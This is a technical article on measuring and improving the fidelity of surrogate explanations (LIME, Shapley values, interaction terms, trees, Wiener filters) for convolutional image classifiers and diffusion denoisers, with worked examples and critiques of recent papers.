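*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to score surrogates of CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption matches an image. On the four-region network, the least-squares surrogate scores 0.58 uncentred instead of 0.50. The uncentred R² is never lower than the centred one, and it can be much higher if the average output is large. Adding 10 to every output of the network leaves the centred R² at 0.50 but raises the uncentred one to 0.999, although the surrogate describes the effect of the regions no better than before. A classifier's raw class scores contain an arbitrary offset of this kind, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

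The centred and uncentred forms rank competing surrogates in the same order on any one image, so either form works for that comparison. But an uncentred 0.9 is not comparable with a centred 0.9 from another paper.

### The fit depends on the masks

If each region of the four-region network stays intact with probability $p$, the best additive surrogate has

$$R^2=\frac{5p^2}{2p^2+2p+1}$$

This is 0.92 at $p=0.9$, 0.72 at $p=0.7$, 0.50 at $p=0.5$ and 0.04 at $p=0.1$. The network is the same throughout. At $p=0.9$, about 95% of the sampled strips are either intact or missing a single region. There are five distinct strips of this kind, and a surrogate with four weights and a constant can match all five exactly. At $p=0.5$, these five make up only 31% of the sample, and the surrogate also has to predict what happens when several regions are missing.

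A surrogate fitted to one kind of mask can do very badly on another:

| Surrogate | R² on masks with p = 0.5 | R² on masks with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit at p = 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Best fit at p = 0.9 | −3.74 | 0.92 |
| Shapley values | −1.36 | 0.42 |

The Shapley surrogate is exact on the intact strip and on the fully masked one, but on uniform masks it predicts the network's output much worse than a constant would. Most of the error is a constant offset, since the surrogate's average output over the 16 masks is 1 and the network's is 0.25. Subtracting 0.75 from all the surrogate's outputs would raise its R² to 0.44. The Shapley values may still be what a user wants, since they divide up the output for the intact strip, but they poorly predict the network's response to half-masked strips.

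*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik et al., 2025) builds this dependence into its definition of fit, "p-faithfulness", which is the expected squared error over masks that keep each input with probability $p$. The paper explains CLIP's output for 1,000 image–caption pairs, using surrogates with added terms for pairs of inputs. Surrogates fitted at $p=0.7$ better predicted the effect of deleting up to half of the input, and those fitted at $p=0.3$ were better beyond that point. The image encoders were transformers, but the table above shows the same dependence in a convolutional network.

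Baniecki and colleagues also compared their surrogates with heatmap methods, whose values are not on the scale of the model's output. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which makes this comparison possible because it measures only how well each method orders the masked inputs. For the same reason, it is unaffected by errors in level or scale. All three surrogates in the table put the 16 masks in the same order, so they have the same rank correlation with the network, although their R² on uniform masks ranges from −3.74 to 0.50.

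Comparisons between methods can go wrong in the same way. Tan and colleagues report that variants of their method, GLIME, fit a ResNet-18 classifier with a higher R² than LIME does. By their description, each method's R² is computed on its own samples, and some variants sample much closer to the original photograph. Nearly any network is close to linear in a small enough neighbourhood, so the higher R² of those variants may come from easier inputs, as it does when $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the four-region network.

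### Why a fit is poor

A trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same image, so the surrogate's error contains no measurement noise. The error comes from too few masks, the penalty on the weights, or nonlinearity in the network.

A surrogate fitted to too few masks looks good on those masks and bad on new ones. Suppose the best possible surrogate over 60 superpixels has an R² of 0.50. If its errors behave roughly like random noise, standard regression formulas predict that a fit to 150 masks (the default in the deel-ai package) will score about 0.70 on those masks and 0.15 on held-out ones. With 1,000 masks, the scores are about 0.53 and 0.47. Even if the output were unrelated to the regions, 60 weights fitted to 150 masks without a penalty would reach an R² of about 0.40 on those masks.

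The penalty matters when the locality weights are tiny. For coin-flip masks, a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$ multiplies each surrogate weight by roughly

$$\frac{n\bar\pi/4}{n\bar\pi/4+\lambda}$$

where $n$ is the number of copies and $\bar\pi$ is their average locality weight. With 1,000 copies, $\lambda=1$ and an average of 0.5, the penalty shrinks the weights by less than 1%. It halves them if the average locality weight is 0.004. If the locality weights are practically zero, the surrogate weights are too, and the surrogate is a constant with an R² of about 0.

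Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's poor fit to this mechanism. In their experiments with 2,048 copies per photograph, LIME's R² was close to 0 at kernel widths of 0.25 and 0.5. Dropping the locality weights made its explanations clearly more stable at these widths. Dropping only the penalty helped much less, because the regression then depended on the few copies with non-negligible weights. At widths of 1 and 5, neither change made much difference.

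The penalty can flatten the surrogate, but whether it does in a given run depends on the formula for the locality weights. With the formula that Garreau and Mardaoui give for the LIME package, the penalty could not have done so. Anyone who gets an R² near 0 should print the locality weights before concluding that the network is nonlinear.

Tan and colleagues also derive how many copies are enough for the weights to settle. The number for LIME contains the factor $2^{8d}$, where $d$ is the number of superpixels, and the number for their own version doesn't. This comparison can't prove their conclusion that LIME needs exponentially more copies, because both numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary. For example, at a width of 0.25, the number for their own version contains the factor $e^{64}$, or about 6 × 10²⁷, but they needed only a few hundred copies in practice.

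More sampling does not remove the error that nonlinearity causes. The fit to the four-region network used all 16 masks and no penalty, and its R² was still 0.50.

The causes respond differently to changes in the fit. The quickest check is to refit on the same masks with $\lambda=0$. If the held-out R² rises, the penalty was too strong. If it falls, the penalty was suppressing sampling noise and the fit needs more masks. As the number of masks grows, the R² on the fitted masks falls and the held-out R² rises until they nearly meet. With no penalty, the value they approach is the highest R² that any weighted sum of these regions can reach on this kind of mask, and the remaining gap to 1 is due to nonlinearity.

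As a further check, one can fit a more flexible model to the same kind of data (mask vectors and the model's outputs). Thies and colleagues use boosted decision trees, which can represent joint effects of several regions. If the trees predict the outputs for held-out masks much better than the weighted sum does, the network contains joint effects that the sum misses. If they do no better, that proves little, because the trees may also need more masks. With few regions, one can evaluate every mask instead of sampling. For example, a ResNet-18 image classifier that Thies and colleagues test has 14 regions, and so only 16,384 possible masks.

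### Matching the network and matching the truth

R² against the network measures how closely the surrogate matches the network, not whether either is right. Eshbaugh studied this difference using the linearity score, the centred R² between a network and its best linear surrogate over a distribution of data. His networks were small and fully connected, with one or two hidden layers of 16 to 128 units and no convolutions. As a first check, he trained a network on noisy values of $x\sin x$ between −4 and 4. The network reached an R² of 0.98 against these values, but its linearity score was −0.01, as expected for a curve that no sloping line follows.

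His insurance result had a linearity score of 0.92, but against the true costs the surrogate scored 0.67, lower than both the network (0.87) and the direct regression (0.78).

Part of this result was certain in advance. On the data where both are fitted, the direct regression is by definition the best linear predictor of the costs, so no linear surrogate can score above 0.78, however closely it matches the network. But the size of the gap between 0.78 and 0.67 is strange. Let $y$ be the costs, scaled to a variance of 1, let $f$ be the network, and let $P$ stand for taking the best linear fit. If all the fits are optimal on the same distribution, the surrogate's error splits into two parts:

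$$\underbrace{E(y-Pf)^2}_{0.33}=\underbrace{E(y-Py)^2}_{0.22}+\underbrace{E\big(P(y-f)\big)^2}_{0.11}$$

The last term is the part of the network's error that a linear regression could predict. The network's total error is 0.13, so about 85% of it would be linearly predictable. Adding one linear regression to the network's output would then raise its score from 0.87 to 0.98, an easy improvement that training failed to find. The linearity score makes this even less plausible, because the four figures can all be right only if the network's predictions have about a third more variance than the costs. A network trained to minimise squared error usually has predictions that vary less than its target.

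It's more likely that the figures don't all come from optimal fits on the same data. Estimation error is one possible explanation, and Eshbaugh gives neither a spread nor a sample size for this experiment. A simpler version of his claim still holds. If the network's accuracy is 0.87 and the best linear model's is 0.78, every linear surrogate is at least 0.09 less accurate than the network, whatever its fidelity.

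His second experiment used California house prices. He trained on districts in the middle 80% of incomes and tested on the lowest and highest tenths. Within the middle range, the linearity score was about 0.65 and the surrogate's root mean squared error was 0.199 higher than the network's. In the highest tenth, the score was again about 0.65, but the surrogate's error was 0.086 lower than the network's. A surrogate with the same linearity score can therefore be more or less accurate than the network. The network's own error rose from 0.52 in the middle range to 0.93 in the highest tenth, so the surrogate was more accurate there partly because it did not follow the network exactly.

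In the lowest tenth, the linearity score fell to 0.29, which Eshbaugh attributes to highly nonlinear behaviour of the network. That may be right, but R² also falls if the network's output varies less while the surrogate's error stays the same. Predicted prices probably vary less among the poorest districts. Reporting the squared error and the variance separately would show which explanation is correct.

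### One class or all of them

A surrogate that matches one of a classifier's outputs may be far off on the rest. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) examines this problem for explanations that use concepts instead of regions. A concept is a direction in the network's internal features, which a method may associate with something like a car tyre or a headlight. Each class has a few concepts, each with an importance. The paper proposes a measure called SURF, which multiplies the strength of each concept in an image by its importance and adds the products to get the class score. This is a linear surrogate with no further parameters to fit. SURF then compares all the class scores and probabilities with the network's. The distance between the two sets of probabilities ranges from 0 to 1.

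They tested the measure on explanations of known quality, using a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of objects. The network's final layer is linear, so its weights form a perfect explanation, with a distance of 0. When they replaced the importances with random numbers, the surrogate still picked the network's top class for 97.5% of the images, but the distance rose to 0.862, almost as high as for a completely random explanation (0.883). Part of such a distance can come from scale alone, since shrinking all the class scores flattens the probabilities without changing their order. But the order was mostly lost too, with a rank correlation of 0.13 between the surrogate's outputs and the network's.

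An older measure gave a perfect score to the explanation with random importances, because its surrogate does not use the importances. The surrogate rebuilds the network's internal features from the concepts and passes them through the original final layer. Kumar and Ahuja argue that the surrogate in a test should use everything the explanation contains and do only the calculation that a reader of the explanation could do.

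They then applied SURF to seven published methods, with five concepts per class. Five of the seven matched the network's top class for more than 90% of the images, but their distances ranged from 0.195 to 0.878. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. They don't say what distance would be acceptable, and five concepts per class is a tight limit, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than that conclusion. Even with these limitations, the gap between top-class agreement and the other measures is large enough to matter.

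For a surrogate over image regions, checking more classes takes almost no extra computation, because one run of the classifier returns the scores for every class. The same masked images can be used to fit and score a separate surrogate for each class. A claim about why the network chose "husky" over "wolf" requires a surrogate that fits the difference between those two scores well, and a high R² for "husky" alone does not guarantee that.

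LIME users, too, often look at only part of the surrogate, the few regions with the highest weights, while the R² measures the fit of the full surrogate. In the four-region network, keeping only the two middle regions and refitting the constant lowers the surrogate's R² on uniform masks from 0.50 to 0.40.

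## What stacked convolutions do that a sum over regions cannot

On uniform masks, the best additive surrogate misses half of the four-region network's variance. That half comes from joint effects of regions, which the network's two convolution layers create. An additive surrogate cannot reproduce these effects with any choice of weights.

### How layers build combinations

In the first layer, the bias and the ReLU turn the sum of two neighbouring regions into a product such as $x_1x_2$. Restoring region 1 then changes the result only if region 2 is intact, whereas without the ReLU it would always raise the result by 1. A single weight for region 1 can only average over the cases where region 2 is intact and where it is not.

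The second layer combines $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_3$ into $x_1x_2x_3$ in the same way, so the effect of region 1 depends on two other regions. A third layer of the same kind would produce $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, and region 1 would matter only if the other three were intact.

Stacked convolutions allow a network to respond to combinations of regions, but how much it relies on them depends on its trained weights. If the bias were 0 instead of −1, the sums would never be negative, the ReLU would pass every value on unchanged, and the network would be exactly additive over masks at any depth. With a bias of −0.5, a first-layer unit outputs 0, 0.5 or 1.5 for zero, one or two intact regions, and its best additive surrogate has an R² of 0.95.

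### Where the missing variance is

The functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA stands for analysis of variance) divides a function into separate effects and joint effects. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, use it to connect Shapley values with additive models. It writes the network's output as a sum with one term for every set of regions:

$$f(x)=f_\emptyset+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

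The constant $f_\emptyset$ is the network's average output. The term $f_i$ is the average output for a given state of region $i$, minus the constant. The pair term $f_{ij}$ is the average output for given states of both regions, minus the constant and the two single terms. Terms for larger sets follow the same pattern.

The two-layer network has an average output of 0.25. With region 1 intact, the average is 0.375, so $f_1$ is 0.125 if region 1 is intact and −0.125 if it is masked. The corresponding values for region 2 are 0.25 and −0.25. With both regions intact, the average is 0.75. The constant and the two single terms sum to 0.625, so the pair term is the remaining 0.125.

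If the masks remove regions independently, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the network's output, a result that Enouen and Liu take from earlier work by Sobol. Each region is either kept or removed, so each single-region term is a weight times $x_i$ plus a constant. The constant term and the single-region terms together are therefore the best additive surrogate, and the variance it leaves out is the variance of the interaction terms.

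For the two-layer network, in units of 1/64, the single terms have variances of 1, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 10. The pair terms contribute 8 and the triples 2. The table shows the same calculation for one, two and three layers:

| Layers | Output | Single regions | Pairs | Triples | All four | Additive R² | R² with pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_4$ | 10/13 | 3/13 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
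| 2 | $x_1x_2x_3+x_2x_3x_4$ | 10/20 | 8/20 | 2/20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4/15 | 6/15 | 4/15 | 1/15 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

The last row is a single conjunction, a term that is 1 only if all its regions are intact. A conjunction of $k$ regions has $2^k-1$ ANOVA terms besides the constant, all with the same variance on uniform masks, and only $k$ of them belong to single regions. Its additive R² is therefore

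$$R^2=\frac{k}{2^k-1}$$

If each region is masked independently with probability one half, the best linear surrogate explains 0.67 of the variance in a unit that needs two regions, 0.43 for three regions and 0.27 for four. For a unit that needs all nine regions of a 3×3 block, it explains 0.02. The surrogate explains more than 0.43 of the variance in the two-layer network, even though each of the network's conjunctions needs three regions, because both conjunctions contain regions 2 and 3 and the single effects of those regions add up.

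The variances add up in this way for any keep probability, but not under the Shapley kernel, which does not mask regions independently.

### Regions that need each other and regions that replace each other

Suppose one network outputs 1 only if regions 1 and 2 are both intact, and another outputs 1 if at least one of them is. The first computes $x_1x_2$, as a thresholded sum does. The second computes $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, as max pooling over the two regions does. When a mask removes one region from the intact image, the first network's output drops to 0, while the second's stays at 1.

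On uniform masks, the additive surrogates for the two networks differ only in their constants. Both have a weight of 0.5 for each region and an R² of 0.67. The Shapley values are also 0.5 for each region in both networks, with a constant of 0, so the two Shapley explanations are identical.

Enouen and Liu prove a general version of this. Shapley values can settle every hypothesis about a class of functions only if none of those functions contains interactions. They call the two kinds of interaction synergy and redundancy, but they define them for correlated inputs. An interaction is synergistic if its ANOVA term has a positive covariance with the output and redundant if the covariance is negative. In one of their examples, a model predicts the tree species on a plot of land from altitude and soil type, which are correlated because alpine soils occur only at high altitudes.

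This definition does not carry over to masks. When the masks remove regions independently, a term's covariance with the output equals the term's own variance, which is never negative. The sign of the joint effect still separates the two cases. For regions 1 and 2 it is

$$f(\text{both})-f(\text{only 1})-f(\text{only 2})+f(\text{neither})$$

which is 1 for the network that needs both regions and −1 for the network that needs either. In a larger network the joint effect also depends on the other regions. In the two-layer network, for instance, the joint effect of regions 1 and 2 is 1 if region 3 is intact and 0 if it is masked, so anyone who measures it should average over several masks of the remaining regions.

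Refitting the additive surrogate at a second keep probability is a check that takes less computation. Duplicated evidence gets a weight of $1-p$, as before, but if two regions affect the output only when both are present, each gets a weight of $p$. A weight that rises with $p$ therefore suggests synergy and one that falls suggests redundancy, though the weight of a region involved in both may show neither trend.

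*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes a photograph that Inception v3, a convolutional network, labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. LIME gave the two most important of the photograph's 11 segments weights of 0.4 and 0.3. Masking every segment except the one weighted 0.4 left the probability at 77%. Restoring the segment weighted 0.3 raised it by 4 percentage points, far less than that weight would suggest.

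The two segments may be redundant, but the interaction has two other possible causes. The first is that a probability can't exceed 1. A probability of 0.77 can't rise by 0.3, so this limit creates interactions by itself. Fitting the surrogate to the raw class score avoids this. The second is the masking. Sokol and Flach filled the masked segments with their mean colours, which leaves outlines visible. When they used black instead, the top segment alone produced "Siberian husky" at 59%, so the outlines probably contributed to the 77%.

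### Limits that apply to any choice of weights

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) derives lower bounds on the insertion and deletion errors of additive explanations, whichever method produced the weights. Insertion error starts from a fully masked input, restores a set of regions, and compares the change in output with the sum of those regions' weights. Deletion error starts from the intact input, removes a set, and compares the drop in output with the sum of the removed weights. Each error is the absolute difference summed over all $2^d$ sets of regions.

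Their theorem on insertion is about a sum of two overlapping conjunctions. The four-region network has this form, except that the theorem requires the shared regions and the two unshared parts to be of equal size. Their theorem on deletion is about a single conjunction of all $d$ regions. In both theorems, the total error is at least the value of a linear programme, an optimisation problem that standard software can solve, but there is no formula for how that value depends on $d$.

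You et al. solved the programmes for up to 20 regions and fitted exponential curves to the results. In the introduction they list the growth of the error alongside what they prove, but in the appendix they state exponential growth only as two conjectures, one for each kind of error.

Even if the conjectures are true, they are less alarming than they sound, because the number of sets doubles with each added region, while the fitted total error grows by about 22% for insertion and 94% for deletion. The average error per set therefore falls in both cases. For insertion, we can verify this without the fitted curve. If every weight is 0, the total error is $2\cdot2^{d/3}$, so the average over the $2^d$ sets approaches 0 as $d$ grows.

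All-zero weights explain nothing, but they score well on this measure because a conjunction of many regions almost always outputs 0. In the four-region network, their total insertion error over the 16 masks is 4, the lowest possible for any weights. They do not score well on R², which divides the error by the variance of the output. The formula for conjunctions above is therefore more informative about what a weighted sum loses.

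### How close trained networks are to additive

The four-region network has weights chosen to produce conjunctions. Evidence from trained networks is more mixed.

If masked regions always take the same fixed colour and a network is exactly additive over masks for every image, each region's contribution is the change in output when that region alone is unmasked. This change depends only on that region's pixels, so the network is a sum of separate functions of the regions. Enouen and Liu therefore suggest training such an additive model on the same data as the network. They advise caution about Shapley values if the additive model can't match the network's accuracy.

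They tried this on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. They adapted a ResNet architecture so that each term of the sum could depend only on one patch of the image, or on a 2×2 or 3×3 block of patches. All four models were convolutional:

| Model | Accuracy on 200 species | Accuracy on 37 families |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.0% | 81.8% |
| Sum over single patches | 33.2% | 53.7% |
| Sum over 2×2 blocks | 45.8% | 66.3% |
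| Sum over 3×3 blocks | 46.8% | 66.8% |

Enouen and Liu take the gap as strong evidence that Shapley values oversimplify the network. The gap does suggest that the ResNet combines patches, and the small gain from 2×2 to 3×3 blocks would make sense if some combinations span long distances or involve many patches. But they trained the additive models separately instead of fitting them to the ResNet's outputs, so part of the gap may come from the difference in training. They acknowledge that a different additive architecture might do better. An accuracy gap also can't be converted into the R² of a surrogate on masked copies of one photograph.

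The main evidence on the other side comes from BagNets, convolutional networks that Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019. A BagNet computes evidence for each class from small patches of the image and adds it up. In a comparison by You and colleagues on ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines, a BagNet classified about 50% of the images correctly, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Even the single-patch bird model is far above its chance level of 0.5%. Separate patches evidently contain much of what identifies an object, so additivity over patches can hold approximately.

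The same comparison included a vision transformer that classified about 90% of the images correctly. The two networks differ in architecture as well as in additivity, so additivity alone may not account for the difference of 40 percentage points.

A network that adds up patches can still have a poor surrogate over superpixels. A superpixel's border can cut through a patch, and the patch's contribution then depends on the superpixels on both sides. The one-layer network in the first table works like a tiny BagNet in which each patch covers two regions, and its additive R² is 0.77. The surrogate would fit perfectly only if every patch lay inside a single region.

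Each term in a BagNet's sum is the output of a deep nonlinear network. The terms show which patches supplied the evidence for a class, but how the network combined pixels within a patch is as hard to interpret as in any other convolutional network.

### Surrogates that include joint effects

The simplest remedy is to use larger regions. If one superpixel covers regions 2 and 3 of the two-layer network, the additive R² rises from 0.50 to 0.75 on uniform masks of the three remaining regions. However, the surrogate can then no longer separate the effects of regions 2 and 3.

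#### Adding pairs

A surrogate can also have a weight for every pair of regions:

$$g(x)=b+\sum_i w_i x_i+\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}x_ix_j$$

This raises the R² for the two-layer network to 0.90. But 60 superpixels form 1,770 pairs. LIME's default of 1,000 masked copies is too few to determine that many weights, and nobody could read them all. Using 14 regions is more manageable because they form only 91 pairs.

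Faithful Shapley Interactions are weights of this kind. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines them as the weights of the surrogate that fits best under the Shapley kernel, using terms for sets of up to $\ell$ regions. If the network has no interactions among more than $\ell$ regions, the surrogate reproduces it exactly. For the two-layer network and $\ell=2$, the paper's formula gives the middle pair a weight of 1, each of the four other interacting pairs 1/2, and the single regions −1/6, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/6.

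On uniform masks this surrogate has an R² of 0.84, compared with −1.36 for the ordinary Shapley values. But its weights on single regions are negative, because they compensate for pair terms that become active before the third region of a conjunction is present. Restoring a region never lowers the network's output, so a reader who looked only at these weights would get the direction of every effect wrong.

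An exact calculation needs the network's output for all $2^d$ masks. Existing software also uses memory proportional to $4^d$, or about 10¹² numbers for 20 regions. In Kim and Lee's tests, their algorithm used up to 290 times less memory than their baseline and was up to 280 times faster. It took less than ten seconds with 20 features, not including the time to run the network on more than a million masked images, which will usually take longer for a photograph.

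ProxySHAP, a method by Thies and colleagues, avoids running the network on every mask by fitting boosted decision trees to a sample of masks and calculating the trees' interactions exactly. It can then add an estimated correction for what the trees missed. For interactions among up to $k$ regions, the upper bound on the correction's variance grows with $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of masks, where $n$ is the number of regions. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 regions. With more regions, the number of masks should be far above $n^{k-1}$, and in their experiments on medium-sized problems the correction helped only above 10,000 masks.

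Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP estimated interactions more accurately than earlier methods, often by orders of magnitude. Only one of these datasets uses a convolutional image classifier, the ResNet-18 with 14 regions. The other image classifiers are transformers, as are the image encoders in a separate test on CLIP. ProxySHAP also gave better explanations than the alternatives in that test, but the correction made it about ten times slower without improving the result. A surrogate with explicit interaction terms was sometimes as accurate as the trees or better, so it is worth trying first when there are few regions.

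#### Groups of regions

An explanation can weight a few larger groups of regions instead of every pair. You et al. prove that if a function is a sum of $m$ terms, each depending on its own set of regions, then $m$ groups are enough to remove both insertion and deletion error. The two-layer network needs only the groups {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}. Each group has a weight of 1, which counts towards insertion only if the whole group is present. The theorem does not give a way to find the right groups in a trained network.

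The Sum-of-Parts method learns how to group features. For each image, it selects up to 20 groups, each with 20% of the features, runs the original network on each group separately, and outputs a weighted sum of the results. On ImageNet-S with a vision transformer, its error was 26.7%, compared with 50.1% for BagNet and 9.7% for the original transformer. Part of the advantage over BagNet may come from the stronger underlying network.

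Sum-of-Parts was also tested on a convolutional network that estimates cosmological parameters from simulated maps of matter. The original network had a mean squared error of 0.009, compared with 0.025 for Sum-of-Parts and 0.028 for the best alternative, which kept the 20% of features with the highest Shapley values as a single group. The last two figures each have a margin of 0.002, so the improvement over the alternative is small. In both experiments, the weighted sum is a new model with its own errors, so an explanation of its output does not necessarily explain the original network.

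In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to search for groups of pixels. The entry for two pixels measures how much the effect of one changes as the other changes. Their method starts from an important pixel, adds pixels that interact strongly with it, and uses an image-segmentation model to keep each group within a coherent part of the picture. It then scores each group using gradients.

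A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth approximation before calculating the Hessian, so the interactions they find depend partly on the amount of smoothing. They also count two pixels as interacting only if the pair's Hessian entry exceeds a threshold. A positive threshold favours synergy and misses redundant pixels, whose entries are negative.

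The H-Sets paper reports sparser and more faithful saliency maps than those from existing methods in tests on convolutional classifiers (VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet). The method uses the Hessian, which adds computation. A saliency map does not predict the network's output for a masked image, so it has no R² to compare with a surrogate's.

#### Trees

Sokol and Flach's LIMEtree replaces the weighted sum with a regression tree. Each branching point checks whether one region is intact, and the next check can depend on the result. For the two-layer network, the tree first checks region 2 and then region 3. If either is masked, the output is 0. If both are intact, the tree checks regions 1 and 4 and outputs 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many are intact. This tree has six leaves and matches the network on all 16 masks.

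Sokol and Flach guarantee perfect fidelity for their trees under certain conditions and demonstrate the method on a convolutional image classifier. One tree can cover several classes, which makes it easier to see how the same region affects competing labels.

Trees are a poor choice for effects that add up. If four regions have separate effects of different sizes, a weighted sum needs four weights and a constant, whereas an exact tree may need a leaf for each of the 16 masks. With 60 superpixels, a tree small enough to read can show only a few strong combinations. It makes sense to fit the weighted sum first and, if its held-out R² stays low after adding more masks, to try a shallow tree on the same masks.

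## Replacing the network by linear filters on pixels

A weighted sum over pixels needs no superpixels or masking colour, and a single set of weights can cover many photographs. Its drawback is that, unlike convolution, it does not treat every position alike. One alternative is to use a separate linear map for each photograph, which can be obtained from a ReLU network without any fitting.

### When every layer is linear

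Without nonlinear steps, a stack of convolutions equals one convolution. Applying the filter (1, 2, 1) twice gives the same result as applying (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) once. A layer with the filter (1, 1) followed by one with (1, 3, 3, 1) also gives (1, 4, 6, 4, 1). A surrogate with this five-weight filter matches both networks on every input, so even a perfect fit doesn't determine the individual layers.

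### One set of weights for all images

Suppose a classifier is shift-invariant, with pixels that wrap around at the edges, and the sampling distribution contains every shifted version of an image equally often. Shifting the weights of the best linear surrogate then leaves its mean squared error unchanged, because shifting the images changes neither the network's output nor the distribution. Averaging the surrogates over all shifts gives equal weights at every position, and the average can't have a larger error because squared error is convex.

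The best linear surrogate of a shift-invariant classifier therefore responds only to total brightness, or to the average amounts of red, green and blue in a colour image. Least squares gives this result even when each pixel can have its own weight.

For example, a network can count changes from dark to bright around a ring of eight pixels by applying the edge filter (−1, 1) and a ReLU at each position and adding up the results. If each pixel is independently bright with probability one half, brightening a pixel is as likely to create such a change (when its left neighbour is dark) as to destroy one (when its right neighbour is bright). The linear surrogate's weights are therefore all 0, so it always outputs 2 and its R² is 0.

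If only a quarter of the pixels are bright, each weight becomes 0.5 and R² rises to 0.57. Most bright pixels are then isolated, and an isolated bright pixel always produces one edge. Someone who saw only these weights would conclude that the network measures brightness.

These conditions do not hold exactly in practice. Photographers centre their subjects and keep the sky at the top, subsampling makes the network's invariance only approximate, and zero padding at the borders gives the network some information about position. A fitted pixel surrogate will therefore have unequal weights, but their pattern may reflect how people frame photographs as much as how the classifier works.

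The same averaging argument applies to a shift-equivariant network, whose output is a map that moves with the image. The best linear surrogate is then a single convolution. A Fourier transform shows which one. It writes an image as a sum of waves, and a convolution multiplies each wave by its own factor, the gain:

$$H(k)=\frac{E\big[Y(k)\,\overline{X(k)}\big]}{E\,|X(k)|^2}$$

Here $X(k)$ and $Y(k)$ are the strengths of wave $k$ in the input and in the network's output, after subtracting their averages. The bar marks the complex conjugate. The numerator is the cross-spectrum of input and output, and the denominator is the power spectrum of the input. Engineers call this ratio the Wiener filter.

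Pooling weakens the result, because a U-Net that halves its resolution four times is equivariant at best to shifts by multiples of 16 pixels. The averaging argument therefore applies only to those shifts, and the network's best linear surrogate may need 256 different filters, one for each position within a 16×16 block.

### Denoisers and the Wiener filter

Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it gradually. Each contains a denoiser, often a U-Net, that learns to recover a clean image from a noisy one. Denoisers are a good test of pixel surrogates because the ideal linear denoiser has a simple formula. If the clean images have power $S(k)$ at wave $k$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the gain is

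$$H(k)=\frac{S(k)}{S(k)+\sigma^2}$$

The filter keeps waves that are stronger than the noise and suppresses weaker ones. *A Gift from the Integration of Discriminative and Diffusion-based Generative Learning* (2025) derives the filter for diffusion models under the common assumption that the power of natural images falls with frequency $f$ as $1/f^2$. In suitable units, the gain is then $1/(1+\sigma^2f^2)$. With $\sigma=1$, it is 0.5 at $f=1$ and 0.1 at $f=3$. Doubling $\sigma$ halves the frequency at which the gain is 0.5 and leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) proves this scaling for power-law spectra in general.

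This formula limits what a linear surrogate can reveal about a denoiser. A denoiser that minimises squared error returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. Its error is uncorrelated with its input, so its output has the same cross-spectrum with the input as the clean image does. Its best linear surrogate is therefore the Wiener filter of the data. A U-Net and a transformer that both minimised squared error would have identical surrogates, with weights that describe the statistics of the images and nothing about either network.

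How well the surrogate fits depends on the noise. Suppose a pixel is either −1 or 1, with equal probability, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The ideal denoiser is the S-shaped curve $\tanh(z/\sigma^2)$, where $z$ is the noisy value, and its best linear surrogate is $z/(1+\sigma^2)$:

| Noise (standard deviation) | R² of the linear surrogate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.91 |
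| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 |

Under heavy noise, the denoiser uses only the nearly straight middle of the curve. Under light noise, R² recovers because the right answer is close to the noisy input, and a surrogate that returned the input unchanged would also score 0.94. A more informative measure at low noise is how well the surrogate predicts the network's correction, which is its output minus its input.

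Studies of trained denoisers are broadly consistent with this picture. *Beyond the Estimate* (2026) summarises two from 2024. Li and colleagues fitted linear maps to denoisers and found a Gaussian structure associated with generalisation. Wang and Vastola found that a Gaussian approximation captures the behaviour of diffusion models at moderate and high noise. The ideal denoiser for Gaussian data is exactly linear, so a Gaussian approximation is a linear surrogate at each noise level.

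At lower noise, the more accurate closed-form models are nonlinear. The ideal denoiser for the training set is nonlinear, but it can only generate training images, and trained networks do not behave like it. It averages all the training images, giving more weight to those closer to the noisy image. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) compared and averaged patches instead of whole images. The patch averages matched DDPM++, a denoiser with a U-Net layout, better than the whole-image version did at all noise levels below 3. The best patch size shrank as the noise decreased.

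Linear statistics are still useful here. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that denoisers use small neighbourhoods because of correlations in the images. It chooses each pixel's patch by keeping the positions where the Wiener filter has large weights. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) replaces such all-or-nothing patches with graded weights, tuned to reproduce DDPM++ on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. This reduced the error of three earlier closed-form models, measured on 1,000 noisy test images per noise level. The error fell most at intermediate noise, where the earlier models had been least accurate.

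In an example that Niedoba and colleagues show for one pixel, thresholding destroyed a smooth, graded pattern close to the Wiener filter, and tuning restored that pattern. The Wiener filter thus gives a good idea of which pixels the network compares, though the network does not combine them linearly.

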